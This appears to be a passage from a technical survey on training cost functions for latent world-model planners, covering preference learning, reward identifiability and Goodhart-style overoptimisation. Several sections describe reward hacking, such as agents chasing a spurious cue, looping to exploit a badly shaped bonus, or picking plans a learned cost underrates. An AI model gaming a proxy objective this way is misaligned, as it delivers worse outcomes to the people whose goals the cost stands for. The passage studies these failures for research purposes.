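The method learns from successful runs, but when the planner uses raw distance as its cost, most runs that start in the wrong room fail. The curriculum therefore starts near the goal, where raw distance works well. The planner collects runs from starting positions in a small square around each goal, and the adapter trains on them. The planner then uses the improved cost to succeed from a slightly larger square. In DotWall, three rounds in each of eight increasingly large squares produced 6,121 runs, of which 5,721 reached the goal.

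Successful routes sometimes contain loops, so a filter removes them before the pairs are formed. Some pairs also come from failed runs, where the adapter ranks a state higher if it lies closer to known successful routes. The labels therefore come from time order and a success signal, and partly from the adapter's own earlier estimates.

On 50 test cases with new goals, success rose from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze. Nearly all the DotWall gain came from cases that started in the other room, where success rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In PointMaze all the gain came from routes that needed a detour.

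Mylonas and Spyropoulos then tested the adapter with the wall and doorway in positions absent from its training data. They rendered the ball at 688 positions for each of 16 combinations of layout and goal, and checked whether the cost ordered pairs of positions by the length of the shortest legal route. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 71.9% to 85.8%. For positions across the wall from the goal, it rose from 48.5%, slightly below chance, to 77.1%. The adapter apparently learned something about walls and doorways in general. But the test covered only the cost, not planning. The world model had trained on a fixed layout, so a planner would also have needed predictions that accounted for the new wall.

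The curriculum may not extend easily to harder tasks. A ball's position has only two coordinates, so it is easy to cover with starting points. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that the number of starting points needed grows very quickly with each additional coordinate.

### Counting steps instead of ordering them

A recording shows the order of events and how many steps separate them. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a cost on LeWorldModel's latent states to predict the number of steps between two states. If a recording passes through one state at step 10 and another at step 25, the cost of getting from the first to the second should be about 15. States from different recordings serve as negative examples, and training keeps the cost between them above a minimum. Unlike ordinary distance, the cost depends on direction, since knocking a cup off a table takes fewer steps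 than putting it back.

The labels are step counts in logs of demonstrations, with no human judgement and no reward. Bai and Xiong compared the learned cost with plain latent distance, holding the trained model fixed:

| Task | Original LeWorldModel | Retrained, latent distance | Retrained, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 97.4% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Reacher | 96.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Push-T | 83.6% | 86.0% | 69.0% |

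On Push-T, the learned cost had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the number of steps between two states, against 0.79 for latent distance, but the planner that used it did much worse than the one that used latent distance. Almost all of its failures came after the disc had touched the block, when success depends on small corrections to the block's position and angle. A cost can separate early states from late ones very well and still be poor at ranking two nearly finished states. Switching to latent distance once the disc was near the block closed only part of the gap in performance, with 77.6% success.

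Bai and Xiong therefore use the learned cost only on Two-Room and Reacher. On Push-T and Cube, they keep latent distance as the cost and report the gain from the retrained encoder, which raised success on Cube from 68.0% to 82.2%. Someone has to decide in advance which cost to use for each task. The small gain on Reacher also depends on how the planner combines costs along the path. When the planner scored only the final state, their system succeeded in 74% of episodes, compared with 86% for LeWorldModel.

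These gains aren't comparable with those of Traj-LeWM because the two papers report different baselines. For the original LeWorldModel, Bai and Xiong measured 96.0% on Reacher and 97.4% on Two-Room, while Huang and colleagues list 86% and 87%. These differences are larger than the gain either paper reports on those tasks.

Step counts have a further weakness when the recorded agent wasn't trying to get anywhere. A random walk may take 40 steps between two points that are 5 steps apart. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, deal with this by learning a value function. They charge 1 for every step that isn't at the goal and train the encoder so that the negative distance between a state $s$ and a goal $g$ satisfies

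$$V(s, g) \approx -1 + \gamma V(s', g)$$

where $s'$ is the next state in the log and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Because each estimate builds on the estimate for the next state, the method can join a piece of one walk to a piece of another. The loss also gives more weight to steps that turned out better than expected than to those that turned out worse, so the value leans towards the best route in the data instead of the average one.

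The data were random trajectories, and the only label was whether a state was the goal. Destrade and colleagues tested several versions, and the best used a distance that depends on direction:

| Environment | JEPA trained by prediction | Best value-guided version |
|---|---|---|
| Wall with a door, small steps | 55% | 71% |
| Wall with a door, large steps | 89% | 96% |
| Mazes not seen in training | 54% | 63% |

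The gains shrank or vanished when the encoder had to learn prediction and value together. In the mazes, that version succeeded in only 43% of cases.

Destrade and colleagues also point out that the signal fades far from the goal. If $\gamma$ were 0.98, for example, the eleventh step would cost $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, but the 201st would cost only $0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$. A small error in the network's output could easily hide a difference of that size, leaving a planner far from its goal with little to guide it.

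All four planners learn how to reach a goal that someone else has chosen. Time order, expert status and a success signal don't indicate whether the goal is worth reaching or what the robot may do on the way. If every successful run drags the block across a hot plate, a cost trained on time order ranks the states on the plate as better than the cool states before them, because they come later. This kind of training could replace the goal-distance formula, but not the pain, hunger or empathy terms in LeCun's intrinsic cost.

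### Planners trained on people's comparisons

To learn a prohibition, a cost function needs labels from someone who objects to the prohibited behavior. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained costs for simulated robots on two sets of human comparisons. Crowd workers' choices agreed with the simulator's true ranking in 73% of pairs for one walking robot and 64% for another. The two researchers' own choices about a robot opening a drawer agreed in about 97.6% of the pairs they could decide, though they called 18% of the first batch ties. Their planner mostly searched in the true simulator instead of a latent space, and searching harder often made the real outcome worse.

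*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is a somewhat earlier example of planning in a learned latent space with human feedback. It used a method called ReQueST, which learns a simulator from recordings of people acting safely, then learns a reward from people's feedback on trajectories inside that simulator. With data entirely from human contractors, an agent learned to collect objects in a 3D environment with about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour of standard reinforcement learning.

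DROPJ is the clearest case of a latent planner that learned from human comparisons. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested it on a car-racing game in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They trained a world model on 600 recorded episodes, with a decoder that turns predicted latent states back into pictures. A person then drove inside the learned model for about five minutes, sometimes going off the road on purpose. This produced recordings of both good and bad driving to compare, without risking any real damage.

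A labeller watched 500 pairs of clips from these drives and marked whether each clip was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass. If only one clip was safe, it was automatically preferred. If both were safe, the labeller chose the better one or declared a tie. Labelling took about eight seconds per pair, or 66 minutes in all.

The safety answers enter the cost through a change to the Bradley-Terry loss. Let $\mu$ be the strength of the preference for clip $A$:

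$$L = -\mu \log P(A \succ B) - (1 - \mu) \log P(B \succ A)$$

An ordinary preference for $A$ gets $\mu = 0.75$, a preference on grounds of safety gets $\mu = 1$, and a tie gets $\mu = 0.5$. The loss for a single pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals $\mu$. An ordinary preference reaches this minimum at a cost difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A safety preference doesn't reach it at any finite difference, so training keeps raising the unsafe clip's cost. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that such a cost puts safety first, but it shows only that safety answers produce a larger gradient when the network rates both clips equally. This makes safe plans more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

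In the game, the car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on the same kind of comparisons without the safety questions, but it scored lower than the best of them. Plain preferences had no clear effect on safety compared with labelling single moments as good or unsafe. So human comparisons can teach a latent planner a prohibition, at least a simple and visible one, but here the labellers had to give the reason separately.

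Wrong answers about unsafe clips do the most harm. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the car's behaviour broke down when they corrupted more than 15% of these answers, but it still kept off the grass when they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips.

Because labelling takes people's time, much of the work in this area concerns which clips to show them. ReQueST searches for informative trajectories by optimisation, and the labeller has to wait while it runs, which took over three minutes per clip when Kazantzidis and colleagues used it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) shows people behaviour predicted by a learned model, so that they can judge it before a robot tries it. *UBP2* (2026) plans towards behaviour for which its estimates of reward, dynamics and value are uncertain, to collect fewer uninformative examples.

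Some of these ideas would be hard to apply directly to a JEPA planner. It doesn't need a decoder, so the futures it predicts are vectors that people can't watch. To collect people's comparisons, a designer would have to either train a decoder as well or show only clips of real behaviour. With real clips, people could mark a collision as bad only after one had happened and been recorded.

With DROPJ's questions, a safety judge also can't say which of two unsafe clips is worse. The program records a tie even if one car touches the grass for a moment and the other drives on it throughout. Each such tie pulls the two costs together, but a car that has to choose between a little grass and a lot needs them to differ.

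## Do demonstrations and preferences determine what people want?

A designer could easily fill the gap in DROPJ's data by asking the labeller which of two unsafe clips is worse. Other gaps remain no matter how many questions people answer, because several cost functions predict exactly the same answers. Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of possibilities. The unknown scale of the cost in the pushing example was a mild case of this.

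### Moving cost from one step to another

Suppose a robot at A has to reach a goal G. It can go there directly at a cost of 5, or through B, which costs 1 for the first step and 2 for the second. Now give each place an arbitrary number, its potential $\Phi$. To the cost of each step, add the potential of the place where it ends and subtract the potential of the place where it starts:

$$C'(s, s') = C(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

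Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which we can set to 1. If B has a potential of 10 and the other two places have 0, the costs become:

| Route | Original cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| A to B to G | 1 + 2 = 3 | 11 − 8 = 3 |
| A to G | 5 | 5 |

The step to B used to have the lowest cost and now has the highest, but the route totals haven't changed, because the 10 added on arrival at B is subtracted on departure. Someone who sees only which route an expert takes can't tell the two cost functions apart.

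Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this operation, potential-based shaping, never changes which behaviour is best, and that any other addition may change it without further assumptions about the environment. They were studying the bonuses that engineers add to a reward to guide learning, and they traced some well-known bugs to bonuses of the wrong form. For example, suppose every arrival at B lowers the cost by 3, leaving B doesn't add the 3 back, and the robot can return to A at a cost of 1. Each round trip then costs 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the robot does best by going back and forth forever.

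The guarantee assumes an agent that plans to the end, which latent planners often don't do. In the example, a planner that looks one step ahead goes to B under the original cost, where that step costs 1 and going straight to G costs 5. Under the new cost it goes straight to G, which still costs 5, because the step to B now costs 11. Over $n$ steps, shaping changes a plan's total by $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, so the change depends on where the plan ends. An accurate estimate of the remaining costs, like the learned value that MPAIL2 adds to its seven-step plans, would cancel the part that depends on the endpoint. Without one, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can behave quite differently under two costs that fit the demonstrations equally well.

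### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward can't be detected from each kind of data, even with unlimited amounts of it. The table gives the main results in terms of costs. In every row, the data also doesn't determine the cost of steps that can't happen.

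| Data | Changes that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | Potential-based shaping, and shifts between an action's chance outcomes that keep the same average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential-based shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | None |
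| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Rescaling and, in some environments, many other changes that keep the order of the step costs |

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the costs than a perfect judge, whose choices only rank the clips. In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes are more common when two clips have similar costs, so the frequency of mistakes measures the difference in cost.

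The fourth row applies only when the noise follows the model exactly and judges compare clips of different lengths, including a single step against no step. In most experiments the clips have equal lengths, so adding 1 to the cost of every step raises both totals equally and changes no answer. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a planner whose candidates all have the same number of steps, but it does matter for an agent that can choose when to stop. If the learned cost of every step is slightly too low and falls below zero, the agent reduces its total cost by never finishing.

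Much of the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly all these kinds of data are enough to find the best behaviour if the environment stays the same. Error-free comparisons are the exception when outcomes depend on chance, because they reveal only the order of the costs. For example, a safe route might cost 2, while a gamble costs 1 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2.5. If the planner learns costs of 1, 2 and 2.5 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the order is the same, but the gamble now averages 1.75, so the planner takes it.

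Demonstrations from a perfect expert also provide little information about the cost of states the expert never visits. Almost any cost there fits the demonstrations, as long as it doesn't make leaving the expert's path better than staying on it. A robot knocked off the path therefore has no reliable cost to guide it back.

### When the environment changes

In the example with three places, the robot can leave A by a left door, which leads to B, or a right door, which leads to G. A learner has fitted a cost to each action. Then somebody builds a corridor, so the left door now leads straight to G.

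| | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Left door, before | 1 + 2 = 3 | 11 − 8 = 3 |
| Right door, before | 5 | 5 |
| Left door, after | 1 | 11 |
| Right door, after | 5 | 5 |

Before the change, the left door was the better choice under both cost functions. Afterwards, a robot using the learned cost function goes through the wrong door, because the 10 that function adds for the left door is no longer subtracted at B.

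Letting the cost depend on where an action leads doesn't solve the problem, because the learner then needs a separate cost for "left door, arriving at G" and has no data on that combination. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's results change, then for any expected cost we choose, some cost function fits all the original demonstrations and gives the action that expected cost. A learning algorithm may still choose a sensible cost, but that depends on how the algorithm generalises, since the demonstrations don't require a sensible choice.

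The remedy is to watch people in more than one environment. Any cost function that assigns $1+p$ to the left door, 5 to the right door and $2-p$ to the step from B fits the original behaviour, because $p$ cancels. With the new corridor, a trip through the left door costs $1+p$ in total. If a noisy expert now uses the left door on 98% of trips, the energy-based model implies that it costs 4 less than the right door, so $p = 0$. If $p$ were 10, the expert would hardly ever use the left door.

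A second person with a different discount factor can settle the matter too, even without a new corridor. Someone who multiplies the cost of the second step by $\gamma$ sees the left route as costing

$$1 + p + \gamma(2 - p) = 1 + 2\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,p$$

so $p$ no longer cancels. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the inferred cost of the route shifts the estimate of $p$ by 0.2. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the same error shifts it by 10. The two people therefore have to differ enough for their behaviour to be informative.

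Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result for noisy experts. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 50 numbers. The probabilities of the five actions in each state add up to 1, so the expert's behaviour supplies only 40 independent numbers and leaves 10 undetermined, one per state. An expert in a second environment, or with a second discount factor, also leaves 10 undetermined. Because both experts have the same reward, these 20 unknowns must satisfy 50 equations, one for each action in each state. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

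They tested this with a randomly generated reward of that size, giving the learner perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour and the environment. In six runs from different starting points, the learner reproduced the behaviour of one expert with a discount factor of 0.95 almost exactly but recovered the wrong reward. When they added the behaviour of a second expert with a discount factor of 0.25, the learner recovered the right reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

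*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition on the environments in terms of reward shaping. Two environments aren't enough to determine the true reward if shaping it with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments.

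A designer can also restrict the cost to depend on the state alone, as LeCun's intrinsic cost does. One environment is then sometimes enough. But suppose a robot must alternate between gripping and releasing. Adding 5 to the cost of every gripping state and subtracting $5/\gamma$ from the cost of every releasing state does not change its behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that the ambiguity disappears only if no such division of the states exists and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. The restriction also assumes that people care only about states, which is false of anyone who cares how much effort an action takes.

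For a robot that works in many kitchens, demonstrations from several kitchens are probably the easier option, because few designers will know their demonstrators' discount factors or find two people who want exactly the same thing but differ in patience.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Both experts in that proof choose their actions by a known rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without one. They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour, complete with the person's biases and mistakes. Someone who always takes the cheaper left door fits at least four pairs:

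- The person wants to save effort and plans well.
- The person wants to waste effort but always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The person wants nothing and uses the left door regardless.
- At every moment, the person wants only to take the action they are about to take.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the last three pairs can predict any behaviour that the first one can. Every possible reward fits the behaviour when combined with some planner. A robot that picks one of these rewards and maximises it could incur a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

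Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor suggests, does not rule out the pair whose reward is zero. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Running any matching planner on its reward also reproduces the behaviour, so no matching pair can be much shorter than that. The pair with zero reward needs only the million bits and a few more to write down the reward, so it is among the simplest.

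A sensible pair, by contrast, must separate preferences from mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each price reflects taste rather than the irrelevant number. The behaviour doesn't contain that division, so recording it takes extra bits.

The claim that sensible pairs are longer is a conjecture. The support for it is mostly qualitative. For example, people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures. The argument also holds only for a programming language in which basic operations are short. But the second pair in the list is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It reverses both the reward and the planner of the sensible pair, which takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what a person wants from the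 exact opposite.

Comparisons are also behaviour. If a judge always picked the clip they liked less, their choices would fit the reversed cost exactly as well as an honest judge's choices fit the original. The Bradley-Terry model excludes such a judge by assuming that people are more likely to pick the clip they prefer.

People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions about people, together with enough data, will suffice. Assuming that people usually get easy things right would rule out the person who always does the opposite of what they want. Another approach is to tell the learner what somebody wanted in a few tasks, let it learn that person's typical mistakes, and assume they make the same mistakes in other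 tasks.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help show what they want. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand that loses only if her opponent Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. These opposite wishes lead to the same call through different calculations. A learner that could observe Alice's calculation could tell which wish she had, if it knew what the quantities in the calculation represented.

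Each method in the earlier sections avoids the problem by assuming a planner for the human, usually one that is optimal or makes random errors. The theorem therefore doesn't show that these methods fail, but it means their success depends on how accurate that assumption is.

### How wrong can the model of a person be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for this. They count an error in the behavioural model as tolerable if the learned reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They prove that two rewards do so exactly when they differ only by rescaling, potential-based shaping and shifts between chance outcomes that keep the average. (A weaker standard requires only the same optimal policies.)

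Let $f$ be the model that the learner assumes, which turns a reward into behaviour, and let $g$ be how people really behave. Apart from the case where the model is already right, $f$ tolerates the error exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for every reward } R$$

where $t$ changes rewards without changing how they rank policies. In other words, real people must act just as the assumed people would if they had an equivalent reward.

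A learner that misjudges how consistent people are can still infer costs in the right order. Suppose cost differences influence a person's choices twice as strongly as the learner expects. The person then chooses as the learner would expect if all costs were doubled, so the learner infers costs that are double the true ones. This is harmless unless a designer adds the inferred costs to hardwired terms.

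Demonstrations can mislead a learner about what a person wants if the person is impatient. Suppose the left route has a cost of 4 now and 4 later, and the right route has a cost of 7 now. The right route is better, with a total of 7 rather than 8. But a person who gives later costs only half their weight compares 6 with 7, and takes the left route 73% of the time. A learner that assumes the person is patient infers that the left route's total cost is 1 lower, when it is actually 1 higher. More demonstrations would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

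The test applies to unlimited data and to behaviour that the assumed model allows. If the model rules out mistakes and the data contain one, the outcome depends on the algorithm. The test also gives only a yes or no answer. Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), instead examines how much the inferred reward differs from the true one, and studies small disturbances of the behaviour and wrong model parameters separately.

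A small disturbance in the data can matter when an action is rare. If a person takes the worse of two routes once in 1,000 trips, the inferred difference in cost under the energy-based model is $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$. If recording errors raise that rate to once in 100 trips, the inferred difference falls by a third, to $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, even though the recorded behaviour has changed by less than one percentage point. Dangerous actions are usually rare in demonstrations, so their inferred costs are especially sensitive to such errors.

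### The right answers for the wrong reason

Even with honest, consistent judges, a learned cost can depend on the wrong feature of a scene. Suppose a robot has to put a block in a dish. In every clip the judges prefer, the block ends up in the dish and the arm has moved back to its resting position. In every other clip, neither has happened. The learner could subtract 2 from the cost when the block is in the dish, subtract 2 when the arm is in its resting position, or subtract 1 for each. All three costs predict the same preferences, so the comparisons can't distinguish between them. If the learned cost depends only on the arm, the planner can minimize it by moving the arm to its resting position and leaving the block where it is.

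This is causal confusion, in which the learner relies on something that merely accompanies what people care about. Testing the cost function on new clips from the same source wouldn't reveal the error, because the block and the arm are correlated in those clips too.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) is the first systematic study of causal confusion in learned rewards. On all three of its benchmark tasks, preference learning failed to produce a reward based on the true causes of the preferences, and the resulting behaviour was poor. The study concludes that designers have to choose carefully what to include in the learner's input and what to leave out, since the learner could mistake any extra input for a cause of the preferences. Noise and bias in the preferences make the problem worse.

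The agent's failure isn't always obvious. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on it can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Such an agent looks competent until somebody moves the coin, when it still runs skilfully to the right because that is the goal it learned.

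A designer who suspects a false clue can add examples in which the clue and the goal appear separately. Comparing a clip in which the block is in the dish but the arm is still extended with one in which only the arm is back would distinguish between the explanations above. In the DROPJ experiment, a person did something similar by deliberately driving off the road inside the learned model. But somebody has to think of the false clue first, and it may have no obvious name in a latent state of several hundred numbers.

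### Features that the encoder has discarded

More comparisons can't help if the latent state no longer contains what people care about. Suppose an encoder $E$ turns images of a clean plate and a slightly greasy plate into the same latent state. Then

$$E(s_{clean}) = E(s_{greasy}) \quad \Rightarrow \quad C(E(s_{clean})) = C(E(s_{greasy}))$$

for every cost $C$ that takes the latent state as its input. If every judge prefers the clean plate, the best that any such cost can do is predict a 50% preference. The Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs stays at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ however long training continues. A hardwired cost with the same input is just as blind.

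This is a real risk with a JEPA, because its training rewards representations that are easy to predict. Ignoring wood grain helps when the task is to push a block, but a network trained only to predict how plates move may also ignore a thin film of grease on them.

A loss that doesn't fall is at least a warning, but there may be none if the missing feature usually occurs with one the encoder has kept. Suppose plates that the robot washed quickly tend to be greasy, and the latent state records speed but not grease. The learned cost will penalise speed and predict most of the judges' answers correctly. The planner will then make the robot wash slowly, and if the water is dirty, the plates will come out greasy and still get a low cost.

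Restricting the cost to the latent state therefore removes some ambiguity by ruling out some explanations, possibly including the true one. To check, a designer can fit a cost to the same comparisons twice, once using latent states and once using the original images. If the images predict the answers clearly better, the encoder has probably lost something that matters to the judges. Retraining the encoder on the comparisons, as Huang and colleagues did with Traj-LeWM, could restore it, but only if the comparisons include plates that differ in grease and the judges can see the difference on a screen.

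## Does a planner exploit the errors of a learned cost?

Planners often compare thousands of plans and execute the one with the lowest score. A plan can score low because it is good or because the learned cost underestimates how bad it is, and a search for the lowest score favours both kinds. Small errors in the learned cost may do no harm if the planner compares only a few ordinary plans.

### Choosing among noisy scores

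Suppose a planner compares 100 plans whose true costs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so an average plan costs 0 and a good one has a negative cost. Each plan's learned cost is its true cost plus an independent standard normal error. The lowest of 100 standard normal draws is −2.51 on average. Learned costs have √2 times the spread, so the lowest learned cost is about −3.55 on average. The plan with that learned cost has an average true cost of only about −1.77.

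The half comes from a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for normal errors. With both means at zero, it is

$$E[\text{true cost} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(true cost)}}{\text{Var(true cost)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

Here the true costs and the errors have equal variance, so error accounts for half of the low score. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, they would account for four fifths of it. The lowest score would then be about −5.61, and the plan's true cost about −1.12.

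In both cases the chosen plan is worse than it looks but still better than average, and comparing more plans would lead to a better choice. This depends on how the errors are distributed. Another learned cost might be exactly right for 999 plans in 1,000 and 20 too low for the remaining one, regardless of that plan's true cost.

| Plans compared | Lowest score, normal errors | True cost of chosen plan, normal errors | True cost of chosen plan, rare large errors |
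|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.18 | −1.09 | −1.52 |
| 100 | −3.55 | −1.77 | −2.27 |
| 1,000 | −4.58 | −2.29 | −1.37 |
| 10,000 | −5.45 | −2.72 | −1.50 |

A batch of 100 plans usually contains no large error, so the second cost does better than the first. A batch of 1,000 contains one on average, and the planner picks that plan whatever its true cost. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and the planner picks the best of them, so the result recovers slightly.

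It recovers because all the large errors are the same size. If a longer search kept finding larger errors, the largest one would determine the choice every time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to that of a random option as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and the true value has no upper limit, that average rises without limit instead.

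Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for language, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, and an automated search for text with unusually high scores found only small gains. These results are mildly reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors are probably not independent of true value, and they didn't test a planner's cost.

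Many planning costs, including squared distance, can't fall below zero, so a true cost of 50 can be underestimated by at most 50. This limits errors in a plan's favour, but a very bad plan can still be assigned a cost of zero.

### Why a low average error is not enough

The cost with rare large errors is wrong by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.80 for the one with normal errors. A designer who tested both on random plans would choose the first, but a planner that compared 1,000 plans would do worse with it than with the second.

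In 2024, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that, for a given data distribution, a low enough average error in a learned reward guarantees good behaviour. But for any fixed error above zero, a reward that accurate can still lead to behaviour far from the best under some realistic data distributions, because optimisation moves the agent into situations that are rare in the data.

The largest error among the plans the planner considers matters more than the average error. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves this for errors in a world model, and the reasoning also works for errors in a cost. Suppose no plan's score is off by more than $D$. The chosen plan's true cost is then at most its score plus $D$. Its score is no higher than the best plan's score, which is at most the best plan's true cost plus $D$. The chosen plan's true cost is therefore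 at most $2D$ above the best plan's. In the example with rare errors, $D$ is 20, a thousand times the average error.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that a learned reward's error adds up linearly with the number of steps in a plan, while the effect of the world model's prediction errors can grow quadratically, because each prediction starts from a state that is already wrong. If the cost is off by 0.1 at every step, the total error is 1 after 10 steps and 2 after 20. If each prediction instead moves the state another 0.1 off course, and the cost changes by the same amount as the state, the total error is 5.5 after 10 steps and 21 after 20. In a long plan, the world model may therefore be the larger source of errors for the planner to exploit.

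### Can an imperfect cost be safe to optimise?

A designer might hope for a cost that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies for which

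$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of behaviour counts as an improvement under one reward and as a loss under the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it rates cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because whenever it rates one set of rooms above another, the owner values the first set at least as much.

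This stops being true if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 under both the owner's values and the incomplete reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 under the owner's values and 0 under the incomplete reward. The two rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a change of policy can nearly always raise an imperfect reward while lowering the true one. If the available policies include every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities, this is impossible only when the two rewards rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same result holds for policies that are nearly optimal under the imperfect reward, and for policies that rarely act at random.

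For a finite set of policies, there is nearly always a reward that is imperfect but useful and cannot be hacked. A planner that draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds compares only 9,000 plans, so such a reward nearly always exists for that set. But the next search will draw different plans, for which the same reward may not be suitable, and fitting a cost to demonstrations or comparisons does not guarantee that it will be suitable for either set.

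The definition is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could in principle solve climate change while leaving the plates dirty, even though a search for clean plates is very unlikely to find such a plan. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to common usage, in which a reward is hacked if it tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour but optimising it leads to worse results than that behaviour. By this standard the planner hacks neither cost in the table above, because its chosen plan always beats a random one on average.

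### The same problem in world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the strict definition to predictions. Two world models are exploitable if one policy is better than another according to the first model but worse according to the second. When one of the two is reality, a planner using the other can prefer the worse policy even with a perfect cost. The main theorem shows that if the policies include all small adjustments around some policy, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or scores them all equally. This matches the theorem for rewards.

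World models lack the consolation for finite sets. The paper gives a counterexample in which the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable model. (It also corrects the reward theorem, which needs the extra condition that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one line.)

A weaker guarantee is still possible if a designer tolerates small disagreements. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer accepts a wrong ranking unless both the model and reality see a difference of more than $\varepsilon$ between the two policies. No worse disagreement can then occur as long as the planning horizon is at most

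$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The horizon here is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that count when later rewards carry less weight. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times more accurate allows plans only about nine times as long.

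The formula applies to a finite number of states and is hard to use for a JEPA planner, which usually predicts a single latent state without probabilities. If that prediction is even slightly wrong, the model's distribution puts all its probability on one state and the true distribution puts all of it on another, so $\delta$ is 1. The safe horizon is then $1 + \varepsilon$, barely more than one step. A useful version for latent planners would have to count small prediction errors as less serious than large ones.

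### What happened with learned rewards for language

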